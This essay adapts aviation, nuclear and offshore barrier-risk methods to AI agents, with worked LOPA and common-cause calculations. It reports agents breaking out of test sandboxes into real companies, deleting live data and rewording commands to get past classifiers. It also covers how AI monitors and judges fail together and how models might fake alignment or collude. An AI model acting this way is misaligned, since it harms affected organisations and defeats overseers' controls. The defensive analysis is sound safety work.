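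### Scoring what was left

Companies need a way to decide which close calls justify hundreds of reruns, because many don't. Airlines have had this problem for decades, since they collect large numbers of reports about events in which nobody was hurt.

An industry working group called ARMS developed one method, Event Risk Classification. ICAO's *Aviation Risk Management Solutions (ARMS) and Event Risk Classification (ERC)* (2024) explains that it replaces the usual estimate of an event's likelihood with two other judgements. The reviewer first asks what the most credible accident would have been if the event had escalated, which need not be the worst one imaginable. The reviewer then judges how effective the remaining barriers between the event and that accident were. A grid converts the two answers into a value from 1 to 2,500, and airlines can add up these values to track the total over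 time. The actual outcome has almost no effect on the value, which guards against treating a near miss as a success.

European Union law has a more detailed version. EASA's *The common European risk classification scheme* sets out eight barriers in order, each with a weight, and the weights add up to 18. The reviewer identifies the barrier that stopped the event and then judges whether each later one remained or had failed. Earlier barriers don't count, since the event had already got past them. The reviewer adds the weights of the stopping barrier and the remaining ones, and a table converts the sum into a score from 0 to 9, with a low score meaning that little protection remained.

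Good aircraft and equipment design has a weight of 5. The scheme also includes luck. The seventh barrier, "Protections", includes harm averted "by intangible barriers or providence" and has a weight of 1.

The table below applies the scheme to the internal research model's break-in and assumes that the credible outcome is serious damage to the real company's data. The agent equivalents are an adaptation. ICAO says ARMS was designed only for aviation, and the European weights were written for aircraft.

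| Barrier and weight | Equivalent for the agent | Judgement | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design (5) | Network isolation | Failed before the stop | 0 |
| Tactical planning (2) | Checking the isolation before the run | Failed before the stop | 0 |
| Regulations and procedures (3) | Stating which systems were in scope | Failed before the stop | 0 |
| Situational awareness and action (2) | The model recognises a real company and stops | Stopped the event | 2 |
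| Warning systems (3) | A live monitor that can end the run | Failed, because there was none | 0 |
| Late recovery (1) | The company notices the intruder and shuts it out | Assumed to have failed | 0 |
| Protections (1) | Some lucky limit, such as the session ending | Assumed to remain | 1 |
| Low-energy occurrence (1) | None | Not applicable | 0 |

The judgement on late recovery is based on the July report, in which Anthropic wrote that neither of the two affected organisations it had reached had detected the activity. The sum is 3, which gives a barrier score of 2.

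That score depends on counting the model's recognition as a working barrier. After the resampling, a reviewer could fairly move the stop to the "Protections" row and count it as providence. The sum and the score then both fall to 1. In the EASA scheme, each step down multiplies the risk value by ten, so a reviewer who learned nothing new except that the stop was lucky would rate the same event ten times as serious.

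The scheme gives a barrier that the reviewer assumes remained as many points as one known to have remained, and this weakness matters even more for agents. If the reviewer had assumed, without checking, that a live monitor would have caught the agent later and that the company would have noticed it, the sum would have been 7 and the score 4. The event would then have looked a hundred times less serious than it does in the table. Anyone who uses the scheme for agents should give no points to an untested barrier.

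The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Accident Sequence Precursor programme calculates a probability instead of adding up points. It takes the failures that occurred at a plant as given and uses a model of the plant to work out the chance that they would have led to reactor core damage. An event counts as a precursor if that chance was at least one in a million. For agents, resampling can supply one of the numbers such a calculation needs. With the isolation already gone and the model inside a real company's system, it had a 94.5% chance of carrying on for at least another 10 actions.

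## How much protection is left without the accidental barriers?

A company can use layer of protection analysis (LOPA) to estimate its risk before anything goes wrong. If it leaves out the accidental barriers, the result shows how much protection the company itself has built.

The formula is a chain of multiplications:

frequency of harm = frequency of the first event × PFD₁ × PFD₂ × …

Each PFD is the probability of failure on demand of one independent protection layer.

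In the customer-database example, suppose agents try to delete live records five times a year, the action classifier misses one attempt in ten, and the account's permissions fail to stop one in a hundred. These numbers are illustrative, and a 10% miss rate is optimistic, since Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of overeager actions. The company can then expect 5 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.005 losses a year, or one every 200 years.

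A manager might object that the agent faces other obstacles. Bulk deletions need a maintenance password, which nobody happens to have saved where the agent can find it, and the agent's usual command fails because the live table has a different name. If the agent can find the password one time in ten and the command works one time in five, the estimate falls to 0.005 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0001 losses a year, or one every 10,000 years.

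The second figure is fifty times lower because of barriers the company didn't design. If the company's limit is one loss in 1,000 years, it meets that limit with the accidental barriers and exceeds it by a factor of five without them. Someone who saved the password and renamed the table would remove that fiftyfold reduction without changing any of the designed safeguards.

Accidental barriers can also distort the first number in the formula. A company that counts only the attempts that did damage or set off an alert will miss attempts that failed because of a wrong table name. Bridges and colleagues have seen plants make a similar mistake with failure rates, by not counting failures that someone corrected before they caused a problem.

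### When one mistake disables both layers

The calculation so far assumes that the classifier and the permissions fail independently. Suppose, though, that engineers have a maintenance profile for the agent. It uses an administrator account, and it turns the classifier off because the classifier kept blocking maintenance scripts. If somebody has started the agent with this profile by mistake on 1% of the attempts, neither layer works on those attempts, and both work as before on the rest:

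5 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1 × 0.01) ≈ 0.055

That is about one loss in 18 years, a rate eleven times the first figure. About nine-tenths of the risk now comes from the profile. A classifier ten times better would reduce the total only to 0.050, while halving the number of mistaken starts would reduce it to 0.030.

The manager's estimate is even less accurate. A maintenance profile would probably include both the maintenance password and the correct table names, so the accidental barriers would disappear on the same attempts as the designed ones. The expected loss would then be about 0.05 a year, 500 times the manager's estimate.

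This is a common-cause failure, like a misconfigured sandbox profile in a product that skips approval prompts for sandboxed commands. Rausand and Lundteigen compare definitions of the term in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*. The international standard IEC 61508 counts only failures that bring down the whole system, but the nuclear industry's definition covers any faults that exist at the same time, or within a short time of each other, because of a shared cause. The nuclear definition is more useful here because it would cover the misconfigured profile even before an agent tried to delete something.

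A circumstance can also share a cause with the event it is supposed to limit. Bridges and colleagues describe an electrically heated water pipe in Houston that loses power once a year. Freezing weather lasts about one week in 52, so multiplying the two rates gives a frozen pipe about once every 50 years. But cold weather causes some power failures. If one failure in four came during a freeze, the pipe would freeze every four years.

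Engineers often model common causes of failure with a "beta factor", the fraction of a component's failures that it shares with others. If two identical valves each fail one time in 100, and their failures are independent, they fail together one time in 10,000. With a beta factor of 5%, they fail together about six times as often, and with 12%, about 13 times as often.

*Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) estimated the factor from about 12,000 maintenance notifications at six oil and gas installations. The estimate for shutdown valves was 12%, while the standard handbook assumed 5%. Across all the equipment studied, the estimates ranged from 11% to 20%, compared with 5% to 7% in the handbook. They also varied greatly between installations, some of which had no shared failures for certain equipment. Since handbook figures can be this inaccurate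 for valves, a company shouldn't use one for its agents.

### Looking for what the layers share

A team can find common causes by listing what each layer depends on and checking which items appear more than once. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026), a paper on CERN's particle accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider, lists things that barriers may share, such as a sensor, a power supply, a software process or a maintenance procedure. For agents, I would start with credentials, configuration, staff and models.

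The company can check whether any credential the agent can use also lets it change the classifier's rules, widen its own permissions or delete the backups. It can also check whether one file or profile controls several layers, by starting the agent in every available profile, connected to a disposable copy of the database, and seeing which layers still work.

Staff can introduce the same mistake in several places. Bridges and colleagues mention people miscalibrating several sensors at once. Similarly, an engineer who believes that a database holds only test data might both widen the agent's permissions and add an exception to the classifier.

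One barrier can also change how people treat another. Busby and Hughes (2003), in *Effects That Defeat Risk Reducing Measures*, studied 50 drilling accidents and the 116 barriers that had failed or been missing. In one case, designers had added an automatic cut-off as a backup for an operator who forgot to stop filling a tank. The operator saw the cut-off, relied on it alone and walked away. An engineer who knows that a classifier checks every command may read the approval prompts less carefully, so the company should measure how well people review commands while the classifier is on.

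An agent and its reviewer can make the same mistake if both use the same model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same provider or family. A judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given that answer itself. If a misleading name makes an agent mistake the live database for the test copy, a reviewer built on the same model may well agree.

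The checklists by Hauge and colleagues distinguish the root cause of a failure from the coupling factor, the reason the failure affects several components. The distinction is useful because a company can often remove the coupling when it can't remove the cause. For example, engineers will sometimes pick the wrong profile, but if the profile can't switch off the classifier, that mistake disables only one layer.

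### How strongly safeguards fail together

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how often safeguards for agents miss the same actions. The test set had 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of which should have been blocked. One safeguard was a set of 174 fixed rules that match patterns in an action's text. The others were AI judges, models that read the action and return a verdict.

The rules missed 13.4% of the harmful actions and one judge missed 10.5%. Only 1.3% got past both, close to the roughly 1.4% expected if their mistakes were unrelated. But with two Claude models that each missed 10.5%, 5.2% got past both, compared with the 1.1% expected if their mistakes were unrelated.

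Yang converts such results into a number of independent layers, n, by dividing the logarithm of the joint miss rate by the logarithm of the layers' average miss rate (their geometric mean). For the two Claude models:

n = ln(0.052) / ln(0.105) ≈ 1.3

The second judge added about a third of a layer. A judge from another vendor, DeepSeek, was no more independent of the rest. When we count escalations to a human as misses, the rules plus any one judge provided 1.9 to 2.1 layers.

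This is good evidence for combining different kinds of check, but the rules weren't always useful. They missed 53% of a set of cloud-computing actions they weren't written for. On a test set from another team, where every safeguard missed most of the harmful actions, the rules were only about halfway between independent and fully dependent. Improving a layer also doesn't necessarily improve the stack. Yang added rules that cut the rule set's miss rate by a fifth, but the new rules caught nothing that three judges together had missed.

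Larger panels of judges have the same problem on other tasks. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine was worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent votes, and changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

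Giving the reviewers different information may help more. In *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, Zanolini (2026) found that payment-approval monitors reading the same document could be fooled together. Zanolini recommends counting independent sources instead of votes, and including a rule engine whose decisions persuasive text can't change. For the database, one reviewer could read the agent's command while another checks the server's own record of which database it is.

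If a company has measured the correlation between two layers, it can correct the LOPA product. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for two layers with failure probabilities p₁ and p₂ and correlation ρ:

P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

A correlation of only 0.2 between classifier and permission failures raises the chance that both fail from 0.1% to 0.7%. The formula applies to two layers that receive the same input, but in a real deployment one layer may change the input to the next. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that estimates based on measuring each layer separately understated what got through the assembled stack, so it is better to test the layers together.

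### Training methods that fail together

The five attempted deletions a year depend partly on how the developer trained the model. Developers use several training methods, but counting each as another layer of protection could be badly wrong, as Dung and Mai (2025) explain in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. Ten methods that each fail one time in ten would all fail together one time in ten billion if their failures were independent, but one time in ten if they always failed in the same conditions. In that case, nine of the methods would add no protection.

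Dung and Mai compared seven methods against seven conditions in which a method might fail. Three of the methods fit easily into the way companies already train models:

- reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer
- reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which another model does the rating
- weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model

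All three methods are vulnerable to the same five problems. AI abilities may advance too far or too suddenly for the supervisor to keep up. A model may learn early in training to fake good behaviour. Later training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, may make its behaviour worse in general. Judging an answer may be no easier than producing it. The model may also apply its training in dangerous ways in new situations. In the two methods that use AI supervisors, the models might also collude.

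The other four methods have different weaknesses. Debate, in which two models argue before a human judge, shares only one weakness with representation engineering, which adjusts a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. Their shared weakness is dangerous behaviour in new situations, which threatens six of the seven methods. Dung and Mai therefore suggest more research on combining debate with representation engineering. The remaining methods avoid most of the conditions, but they are so expensive, or reduce performance so much, that companies may not adopt them.

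Dung and Mai call this analysis exploratory, and it rests on argument instead of measurement. Their text and summary table are also inconsistent in places. For example, they write that models trained by iterated amplification, in which a person breaks tasks into parts for AI systems, may be prone to deception and collusion, but the table marks the method as safe from both. The conclusion about the three common methods is more secure, because those methods work in such similar ways. A developer that has used all three should measure how often the finished model attempts a deletion and use that as the first number in the LOPA, instead of multiplying the methods' failure rates.

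### An agent that looks for the gap

A fixed failure probability may not describe a barrier against an agent at all. The gas behind a stuck valve doesn't affect whether the valve stays stuck, but an agent that meets a refusal can read the error message and try something else.

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, make this objection about human attackers. In their example, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has a 60% chance. A successful attack would kill a million people. The defender can cut that to 100,000 for one of the attacks, or to 200,000 for both. Under the usual analysis, the attacker is expected to choose B, so the defender spends everything on defending against B. But if the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work, they will switch to A in the 40% of cases where it wouldn't. Defending only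 against B then saves an expected 540,000 lives, while defending against both saves 576,000.

Agents can do this kind of research with very little effort. The wrong table name stops four commands in five only if the agent gives up, and an agent that reads the error and corrects the name nearly always gets past it. The agent may also find the missing password by searching old scripts. If it can search ten, and each has an independent 10% chance of containing a working password, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

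Yang's results have the same limitation, because nobody in that study tried to get past the safeguards. Yang warns that someone who knows the rules could word a harmful action to get past all of them.

The objection applies more to some scenarios than others. An agent that mistakes the live database for the test copy isn't looking for a gap in the barriers, so average failure rates are reasonable to use. They are much less reliable once an agent has met a refusal and kept going.

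### A hundred thousand runs

Even without any searching, a small risk per run adds up. Suppose an agent causes a serious loss in one run out of 10,000, and the company makes 100,000 runs a year. It should expect 10 losses a year. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one is:

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^100,000 ≈ 99.995%

The chance passes 50% after about 6,900 runs, which this company would reach in less than four weeks.

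For a 95% chance of getting through the year without a loss, the risk per run would have to be about one in two million. By the 3/n rule from the previous section, testing alone would take about six million clean runs to show a risk that low.

Real runs aren't independent, because they often share a model and a configuration. The average can still be right, but the losses may come in clusters. A company might have no losses for eleven months and then dozens in one afternoon, after somebody deploys the wrong profile. A record without losses is therefore weak evidence about the next deployment.

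### Allowing for agents that search

One reply to the objection is to assume failure for any barrier that the agent can probe. Suppose that one of the five attempts each year comes from an agent looking for a way round a refusal. It can keep rewording its command, so the classifier gets no credit for that attempt, but the permissions keep theirs. With the original independence assumption, the estimate becomes:

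4 × 0.1 × 0.01 + 1 × 1 × 0.01 = 0.014

The total is nearly three times the first figure, and the searching agent accounts for about 70% of it. If nobody has checked the agent's environment for other credentials, we shouldn't assume the permissions would stop that attempt either, and the estimate rises to about one loss a year.

This assumption can be too pessimistic. If each try were independent, a classifier that misses one attempt in ten and ends the run after three refusals in a row would let a searching agent through about 27% of the time. The real figure may be lower, because after refusing one version of a command, the classifier may well refuse the next. In Anthropic's reruns, the auto-mode classifier usually denied Mythos 5's variations as well. A company that has done similar reruns can use its own result instead of assuming failure.

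Ranges are another way to deal with doubtful numbers. Suppose the company expects two to ten attempts a year, the classifier misses 10% to 30% of them, the permissions fail 0.3% to 3% of the time, and the wrong profile is active on up to 2% of attempts. The estimate then runs from 0.0006 to 0.29 losses a year, or from one loss in about 1,700 years to one in three and a half. The true figure is unlikely to be at either end, because every input would have to be at its best or worst at the same time.

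If the company's limit is one loss in 100 years, this wide range extends to both sides of that limit, so it doesn't show that the deployment is safe enough. It can still help the company decide where to start, because removing the profile alone would cut the top of the range by more than two-thirds. Brown and Cox recommend choosing the defence whose worst expected result, across all the probabilities that remain possible, is least bad.

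The company can avoid much of this arithmetic by removing the agent's access to the live database. The agent could clean up a copy on a network with no route to the live one, and engineers could give it a separate copy for investigating bugs. Sakharov similarly puts eliminating or reducing a hazard ahead of adding barriers. If the separation is real, neither a clever agent nor a large number of runs makes a direct deletion more likely.

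But removing access makes some work harder, and people may undo it. Busby and Hughes describe a ladder from which somebody had removed some of the protective hoops so that people could get on and off at certain points, and they conclude that people tend to dismantle barriers that impede necessary work. If engineers regularly need the agent to look at live data, somebody will probably reconnect the agent. A read-only copy that updates every hour might last longer than a complete ban.

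I would remove any access the agent doesn't need for its job. For the access it does need, I would assume that barriers nobody has tested against repeated attempts will fail, and estimate the protection from the rest as ranges.

### When to give no number

Sometimes the company doesn't know enough to give even a range. Bridges and colleagues say that LOPA can't be used if the layers aren't independent, and that the analyst then needs a fault tree or an event tree, which can represent shared causes. The corrected calculations above are simple versions of that analysis, but the analyst can't do them if nobody knows what the layers share.

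Very small results also deserve suspicion. Grattan (2019), in *Accounting for Emergent Failure Paths in LOPA*, argues that when the target is below one in 10,000 a year, a LOPA is more likely to fail because of something it left out, such as shared maintenance, than because its layers fail independently. If there is a 1% chance that the manager's estimate of 0.0001 missed a problem like the maintenance profile, and the true figure in that case is 0.05, the expected loss is about 0.0006 a year. That is six times the estimate, and most of it comes from the possibility that the analysis is wrong.

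The analyst may also have underestimated how bad the harm could be. Bridges and colleagues think that most LOPA analysts studying Buncefield before 2005 would have expected spilled petrol to burn in a pool, because people thought it did not explode easily. At the Large Hadron Collider, an electrical fault in 2008 released helium much faster than in the worst incident that an earlier risk analysis had considered credible. If an agent has broad access to a company's systems, the analyst may be unable to defend any upper limit on the harm, and a frequency for "loss of records" would then describe only one possible outcome.

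The company's risk assessment may be less reliable if the agent can read it. Brown and Cox (2011) point out in a companion article that an estimate of what an adversary will do can be less accurate than a random guess if the adversary uses it. Even an agent that isn't hostile, if it is looking for another way to finish its job, could use a document that lists the least protected routes to choose one.

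In these cases, the company can describe its protection in words. For an agent that looks for another way into the live database, the entry might read: "There is one designed layer, the account's permissions. It was tested in March with the assigned account only. Nobody has searched for other credentials." A manager can tell from this entry what to ask for next, but couldn't from a figure of 0.0001.

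## How are designed barriers kept working, and what is done with accidental ones?

The customer-database company last tested its agent's permissions in March. If an engineer widened them in April, the inventory would look the same, but the barrier would be gone. Offshore oil and gas companies have the same problem with valves that can stand unused for years. Under *§ 5 Barriers*, a rule from Norway's offshore safety regulator, Havtil, staff must know which barriers exist, what each one is for, how well it must perform and which are currently impaired. Offshore companies must then repair impaired barriers or compensate for them.

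### Writing down what "working" means

A performance standard states what a barrier must do in terms someone can check. Joseph (2021), in *Use of Live Barrier Models to Manage Risk*, gives a sample standard from Atlantic LNG, a gas company in Trinidad. The standard requires each firewater pump to reach its design flow and pressure within 30 seconds of the start signal and keep running for at least two hours.

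Hauge and Øien give similar examples for people and documents. Two deck operators must be available whenever a crane is working, and somebody must update each safety-critical procedure within 14 days of any approved change.

The table below sets Joseph's pump standard beside an illustrative one for the agent's database permissions.

| Entry | Firewater pump | Agent's database permissions |
|---|---|---|
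| Objective | Supply water on demand to put out a fire or limit its spread | Refuse any command that deletes live customer records |
| Requirement | Design flow and pressure within 30 seconds, for at least two hours | Every attempted deletion fails, with every credential the agent can read |
| Test | Run the pump at set intervals | Try to delete a dummy customer from the live database, every day and after every change |
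| Evidence | Records of punctual tests with acceptable results | A log of the refusals, and an alert to the database team if a deletion succeeds |

The dummy customer lets the company test the live permissions instead of those in a copy, which might differ. Offshore engineers have fewer chances to test the real system. They can't set off an explosion to see whether the fire detectors survive, so they usually have to verify that sort of requirement during design.

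### Keeping track of what is out of service

On Goliat, a floating production vessel, a status panel shows each safety-critical component as green, yellow or red. According to Hauge and Øien, the panel collects the data automatically. A component can lose its green status if it has reported a fault, somebody has blocked it or a repair is outstanding. It can also lose green status if a test is late, because nobody then knows whether the component still works.

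Joseph's company rates barriers as effective, partially effective or impaired. A barrier with an overdue inspection counts as partially effective, as long as something else, such as redundant equipment, compensates for it. A temporary repair generally counts as impaired once it passes its approved end date, unless someone can confirm that it is still sound. If the database company's standard required a full restore every year, its backup, last restored in full 14 months ago, would be partially effective at best.

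Someone also has to decide whether work continues. In Hauge and Øien's flowchart, staff first try to restore the barrier temporarily, then consider whether they need other measures to compensate. If they do but no such measure is possible, they assess the risk and decide whether production can continue. Under the guidance, the person responsible for the system or its performance standard handles such cases. For an agent, this could be the person who decides whether it may run while the action classifier is down. It's better if that person isn't the engineer waiting for the agent's work.

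Havtil's *§ 26 Safety systems* requires companies to decide in advance what compensating measures they will take when someone overrides or disconnects a safety system. These measures can range from less activity to a full shutdown. A company could also set a limit beforehand, such as Joseph's example of at least two effective groups of hardware barriers against each threat on both sides of the bowtie. Such a limit is easier to agree on before anyone has a deadline to meet.

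Joseph reports that the number of ineffective barriers at the site has fallen by 90% so far. This doesn't necessarily mean that risk fell by 90%, because the model gave all barriers equal weight. Hauge and Øien give an example in which staff repair many minor components while a few critical ones fail, so risk rises even though there are fewer red lights. Some of the fall at Joseph's site may also come from tidier records, since duplicate and out-of-date work orders had been distorting the results.

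### What auditors found wanting

*Towards a holistic approach for barrier management in the petroleum industry* (Øien, Hauge and colleagues, 2015) reviews 28 of the Norwegian regulator's audit reports from 2010 to 2012. Companies repeatedly had performance requirements that were missing, inadequate or not specific to the installation, and poor systems for monitoring the condition of their barriers. On the drilling rig Transocean Leader, the company had recently introduced bowtie diagrams, but the crew knew little about using them. The review can't show how common these problems were, because Øien and colleagues chose some of the reports because they contained findings about barriers.

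Auditors still find similar problems. In March 2026, Havtil audited Equinor's operation of the Valemon field and found five rule breaches, including inadequate monitoring of alarm systems and process safety functions. The trade magazine Offshore lists a slow firewater system among the five. Havtil also found a slow firewater system on another Equinor installation, Gullfaks A, and at Kvitebjørn it found that the emergency shutdown system was not independent enough.

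Auditors can fault a firewater system for being slow only if somebody has said how fast it should be. If a company's standard for its offline monitor is that someone reviews alerts "promptly", nobody can show that the monitor has failed.

Several of the findings concern barriers that more than one company or team had to look after. A 2012 audit of Statoil and Transocean found it unclear who had to pass on safety limits to the contractor monitoring the volume of drilling fluid, which can give early warning of trouble in a well. Joseph found shared systems with no clear owner, some of which eventually failed, and gaps in the records of contractors' work. Equipment that nobody had labelled as safety-critical had no inspection plan. Responsibility for an agent's barriers is often split among the company, the model's developer and a cloud host, so the inventory should name one person inside the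 company for each barrier, even if someone else operates it.

### How often to test

Some faults stay hidden until a test or an emergency reveals them. Suppose they occur at a rate λ and the company tests at intervals of τ. A fault is about equally likely to appear at any time between two tests, so on average it lasts for half an interval before anyone finds it. The barrier's average probability of failure is therefore roughly:

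λ × τ / 2

If a barrier develops one fault in ten years on average and is tested yearly, the average probability that it will fail when needed is 0.1 × 1 / 2 = 0.05. With monthly tests, it is 0.1 × (1/12) / 2, or about 0.004. In a LOPA, the same barrier would count as a tenfold reduction in risk with yearly tests and a hundredfold reduction with monthly tests.

Both figures are averages. With yearly tests, the chance that the barrier has failed is almost zero just after a test and nearly 10% just before the next. The formula also assumes that faults are rare, that tests find all of them and that repairs are immediate. The database company's March test does not find all faults, since it would miss a stray administrator token however often the company repeated it.

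Øien and colleagues give the example of a shutdown valve whose probability of failure must stay below 0.01. The supplier quotes one hidden fault per million hours, which gives a probability of 0.004 with yearly tests. At that rate, 30 such valves would have about one fault in four years, but staff find six in three years. A weighted average of the supplier's rate and the observed rate is four faults per million hours, which raises the probability of failure to about 0.02. Testing every six months brings it back to about 0.009.

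A company can do this only if it counts its faults properly. When Øien and colleagues compared automatic test reports with all the failure reports for a set of valves, the test reports contained only about half of the failures. Staff had found the rest during normal use. Likewise, if an engineer happens to notice that the classifier is off and switches it back on, the company should record that as a classifier failure.

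Software settings can change much more often than valves break. Suppose somebody accidentally loosens the agent's permissions four times a year. By the formula, the barrier would be down about 17% of the time with monthly tests, 4% with weekly tests and 0.5% with daily ones. Testing a valve can interrupt production, but a script can test the permissions every morning by trying to delete a dummy record.

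Frequent tests don't reduce the mistakes a barrier makes while working normally. A classifier that misses one dangerous command in ten will still do so however often somebody checks that it is on. Suppose people also switch it off by accident four times a year. About 25% of dangerous commands would then get through with monthly checks, and about 10.5% with daily checks. To get below 10%, the company needs a better classifier.

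### What Anthropic and OpenAI changed

On August 31, 2026, after its models broke into real systems, Anthropic wrote that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. It had monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but generally it had reviewed only a sample of the transcripts afterwards. A mistake in the configuration could therefore stay hidden for a long time, and there was little else to stop an agent.

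Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices, which it also follows internally. By default, the sandbox should have no outside connection except the one to the model, and someone should verify this before every evaluation. Before starting, the organisation should have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and then try to escape. This test should be closely supervised by people and run without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. The organisation should also check that each exercise is solvable. During the run, a monitor given the permitted scope should alert a person and end the exercise if the model goes outside it.

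Checking before every evaluation is much better than checking rarely, because a configuration mistake can then last no longer than one evaluation. But these practices are not yet full performance standards. Anthropic advises partners to test escape attempts "at length", but doesn't say how many failed attempts are enough or how fast the monitor has to end a run. By the 3/n rule, 30 failed attempts would still be consistent with a success rate of up to 10%, and partners may run an evaluation thousands of times.

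OpenAI is adding automated probers that regularly try to get past a control to see whether it still works, and it is building tools that use its own models to look for weaknesses in its research environments. It wants to move toward continuous red-teaming by agents, though this work is still under way. High-risk code now has two separate layers of network isolation, one at the sandbox and one in the wider computing cluster, so that a failure in one should not open a route to the internet.

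OpenAI also wants to make clear who may pause an activity, isolate a system or approve a restart, much like the offshore rule about who decides. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of discovering concerning activity. Staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so an agent could carry on for an hour. A response within an hour would have been fast enough to limit the Hugging Face attack, which lasted days, but much too slow to stop the nine-second deletion at PocketOS. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds.

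OpenAI says that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI expanded that monitoring after the break-in, so this evidence has the same weakness as Anthropic's replays. The probers should eventually provide better evidence, because they can try things the July agents did not.

### Changes that should trigger a review

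Most faults in an agent's barriers probably come from somebody changing something, so the company should test after changes as well as on a schedule. At a minimum, these five should trigger a review:

| Change | What it can weaken | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| New model | The classifier's measured miss rate, and any reliance on the agent's restraint or inability | The classifier on the new model's actions, and trial runs that include an impossible task |
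| New tool | The classifier and the sandbox, if the tool's calls go around them | A forbidden action through the new tool |
| New credential | The restricted account | A trial deletion with every credential the agent can read |
| New prompt | The stated limits on the task | Trial runs in which the agent has a reason to overstep |
| Longer runs | Limits stated only at the start, and limits on time or spending | Full-length runs with the temptation near the end |

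The harness could enforce much of this by saving a list of the model version, tools, credentials, prompt and run limits that the company last tested, and blocking startup if anything differs. This would also catch prompt changes that an engineer didn't think of as a safety matter.

The harness won't detect changes elsewhere. Hauge and Øien also recommend considering an update to the barrier strategy when external conditions change in ways that could significantly affect a barrier. For the database company, such changes include the addition of real customer records to the test database, a new default setting from the agent's developer, and the departure of the one engineer who knows how to restore the backup. The last column of the inventory lists what would make each item disappear, so it shows which changes to look for.

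### Three choices for an accidental barrier

A company that finds an accidental barrier can turn it into a designed one, replace it, or leave it in place without counting it as a safeguard and monitor whether it disappears. The database example includes a barrier well suited to each option.

The database blocks deletion of customers with open orders. The database team already maintains this rule to keep orders accurate, so it could reasonably make the rule a designed barrier. The team would add "block deletion of live customers" to the rule's stated purposes and name an owner for that purpose. An agent can get around the rule by deleting the orders first, so the team would also have to deny the agent's account permission to delete orders. The daily test would try to delete a dummy customer with an open order, then the order itself. Both attempts should fail, and relaxing the rule should require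 the owner's approval.

Even then, the rule would protect only customers with open orders. An agent with an administrator token might be able to remove the rule, so the analyst would give it no credit on that path. If the same administrator can change both the rule and the account's permissions, the analyst shouldn't treat the two as independent.

The expired administrator token is a better candidate for **replacement**. Its expiry blocks the agent only until somebody renews the token, and that person may have a good reason to renew it and not know that an agent can read the script. The company should delete the token from the script and close the associated account if nobody needs it. It could then search every folder the agent can read each night and remove any passwords or tokens it finds. To test the search, the security team could plant a fake token each week and check that the search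 finds it. If any attempt to use the fake token also sets off an alarm, it can reveal an agent looking for another way in. OpenAI lists "deception-based tripwires" among its new detection measures.

Replacing a barrier is often the only good choice when it belongs to someone else. Anthropic couldn't maintain the Philadelphia police's spam filter, so after the false murder tip it cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations.

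The third item is the table name. The agent's usual deletion command fails on the live database because the table there has a different name. Keeping an awkward name forever as a safety measure would be silly, so the company can **leave it uncredited and watch**. The inventory would give the name no value in the risk estimate, and an automatic check would alert the database team if somebody renamed the table.

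The alert wouldn't have to stop any work, because the company had never relied on the name. But the team would learn from it that more attempted deletions may now reach the designed barriers, and that earlier months without a loss are a less reliable guide to the next month. Meanwhile, each time the wrong name stops a deletion, the company should count it as an attempt.

If the company is short of time, it should start with accidental barriers that are the only thing between an agent and serious harm. It must replace these before the agent runs again, but it can leave accidental barriers that stand behind two tested layers until later.

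### What the upkeep costs

Anthropic stopped external cyber evaluations of its unreleased models while it made its changes, and paused some training environments for several weeks. Earlier in the year, it had moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams had paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work.

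That campaign started in April, but Anthropic says it missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". Three months later, Anthropic disclosed incidents in that area. A large effort can easily miss a barrier that nobody has listed, which is a good reason to do the inventory first.

A smaller company can automate most of the quick tests and leave the rest to people. A trial deletion takes seconds, whereas a full restore may take hours and somebody has to check the result. Joseph found a large maintenance backlog, and also found that planners had left safety-critical tasks out of major shutdowns and then postponed them so the plant could restart on time. If a company can't keep up with its test schedule, it should reduce what the agent may do so that fewer barriers are needed.

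Barriers also get in the way of useful work. Anthropic measured a 0.4% rate of wrongful blocks for its classifier. At that rate, a team whose agents take 1,000 actions a day would have about four wrongful blocks a day. If an engineer spends ten minutes on each, the team loses 40 minutes a day, and somebody will probably look for the setting that turns the classifier off.

Forbidding overrides outright may only hide them. The offshore approach is to allow them but control them. For an agent, an engineer could switch off the classifier for two hours after entering a name and a reason. The harness would give the agent read-only access in the meantime and turn the classifier back on automatically. Anthropic is also building controls to keep its employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections, which would help prevent mistakes like using the wrong maintenance profile.

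The company should use the record of overrides to measure how often the barrier is off, and include that figure in the barrier's probability of failure. If engineers override the same check every week for the same kind of job, the company should change the check or give that job to an agent with less access.
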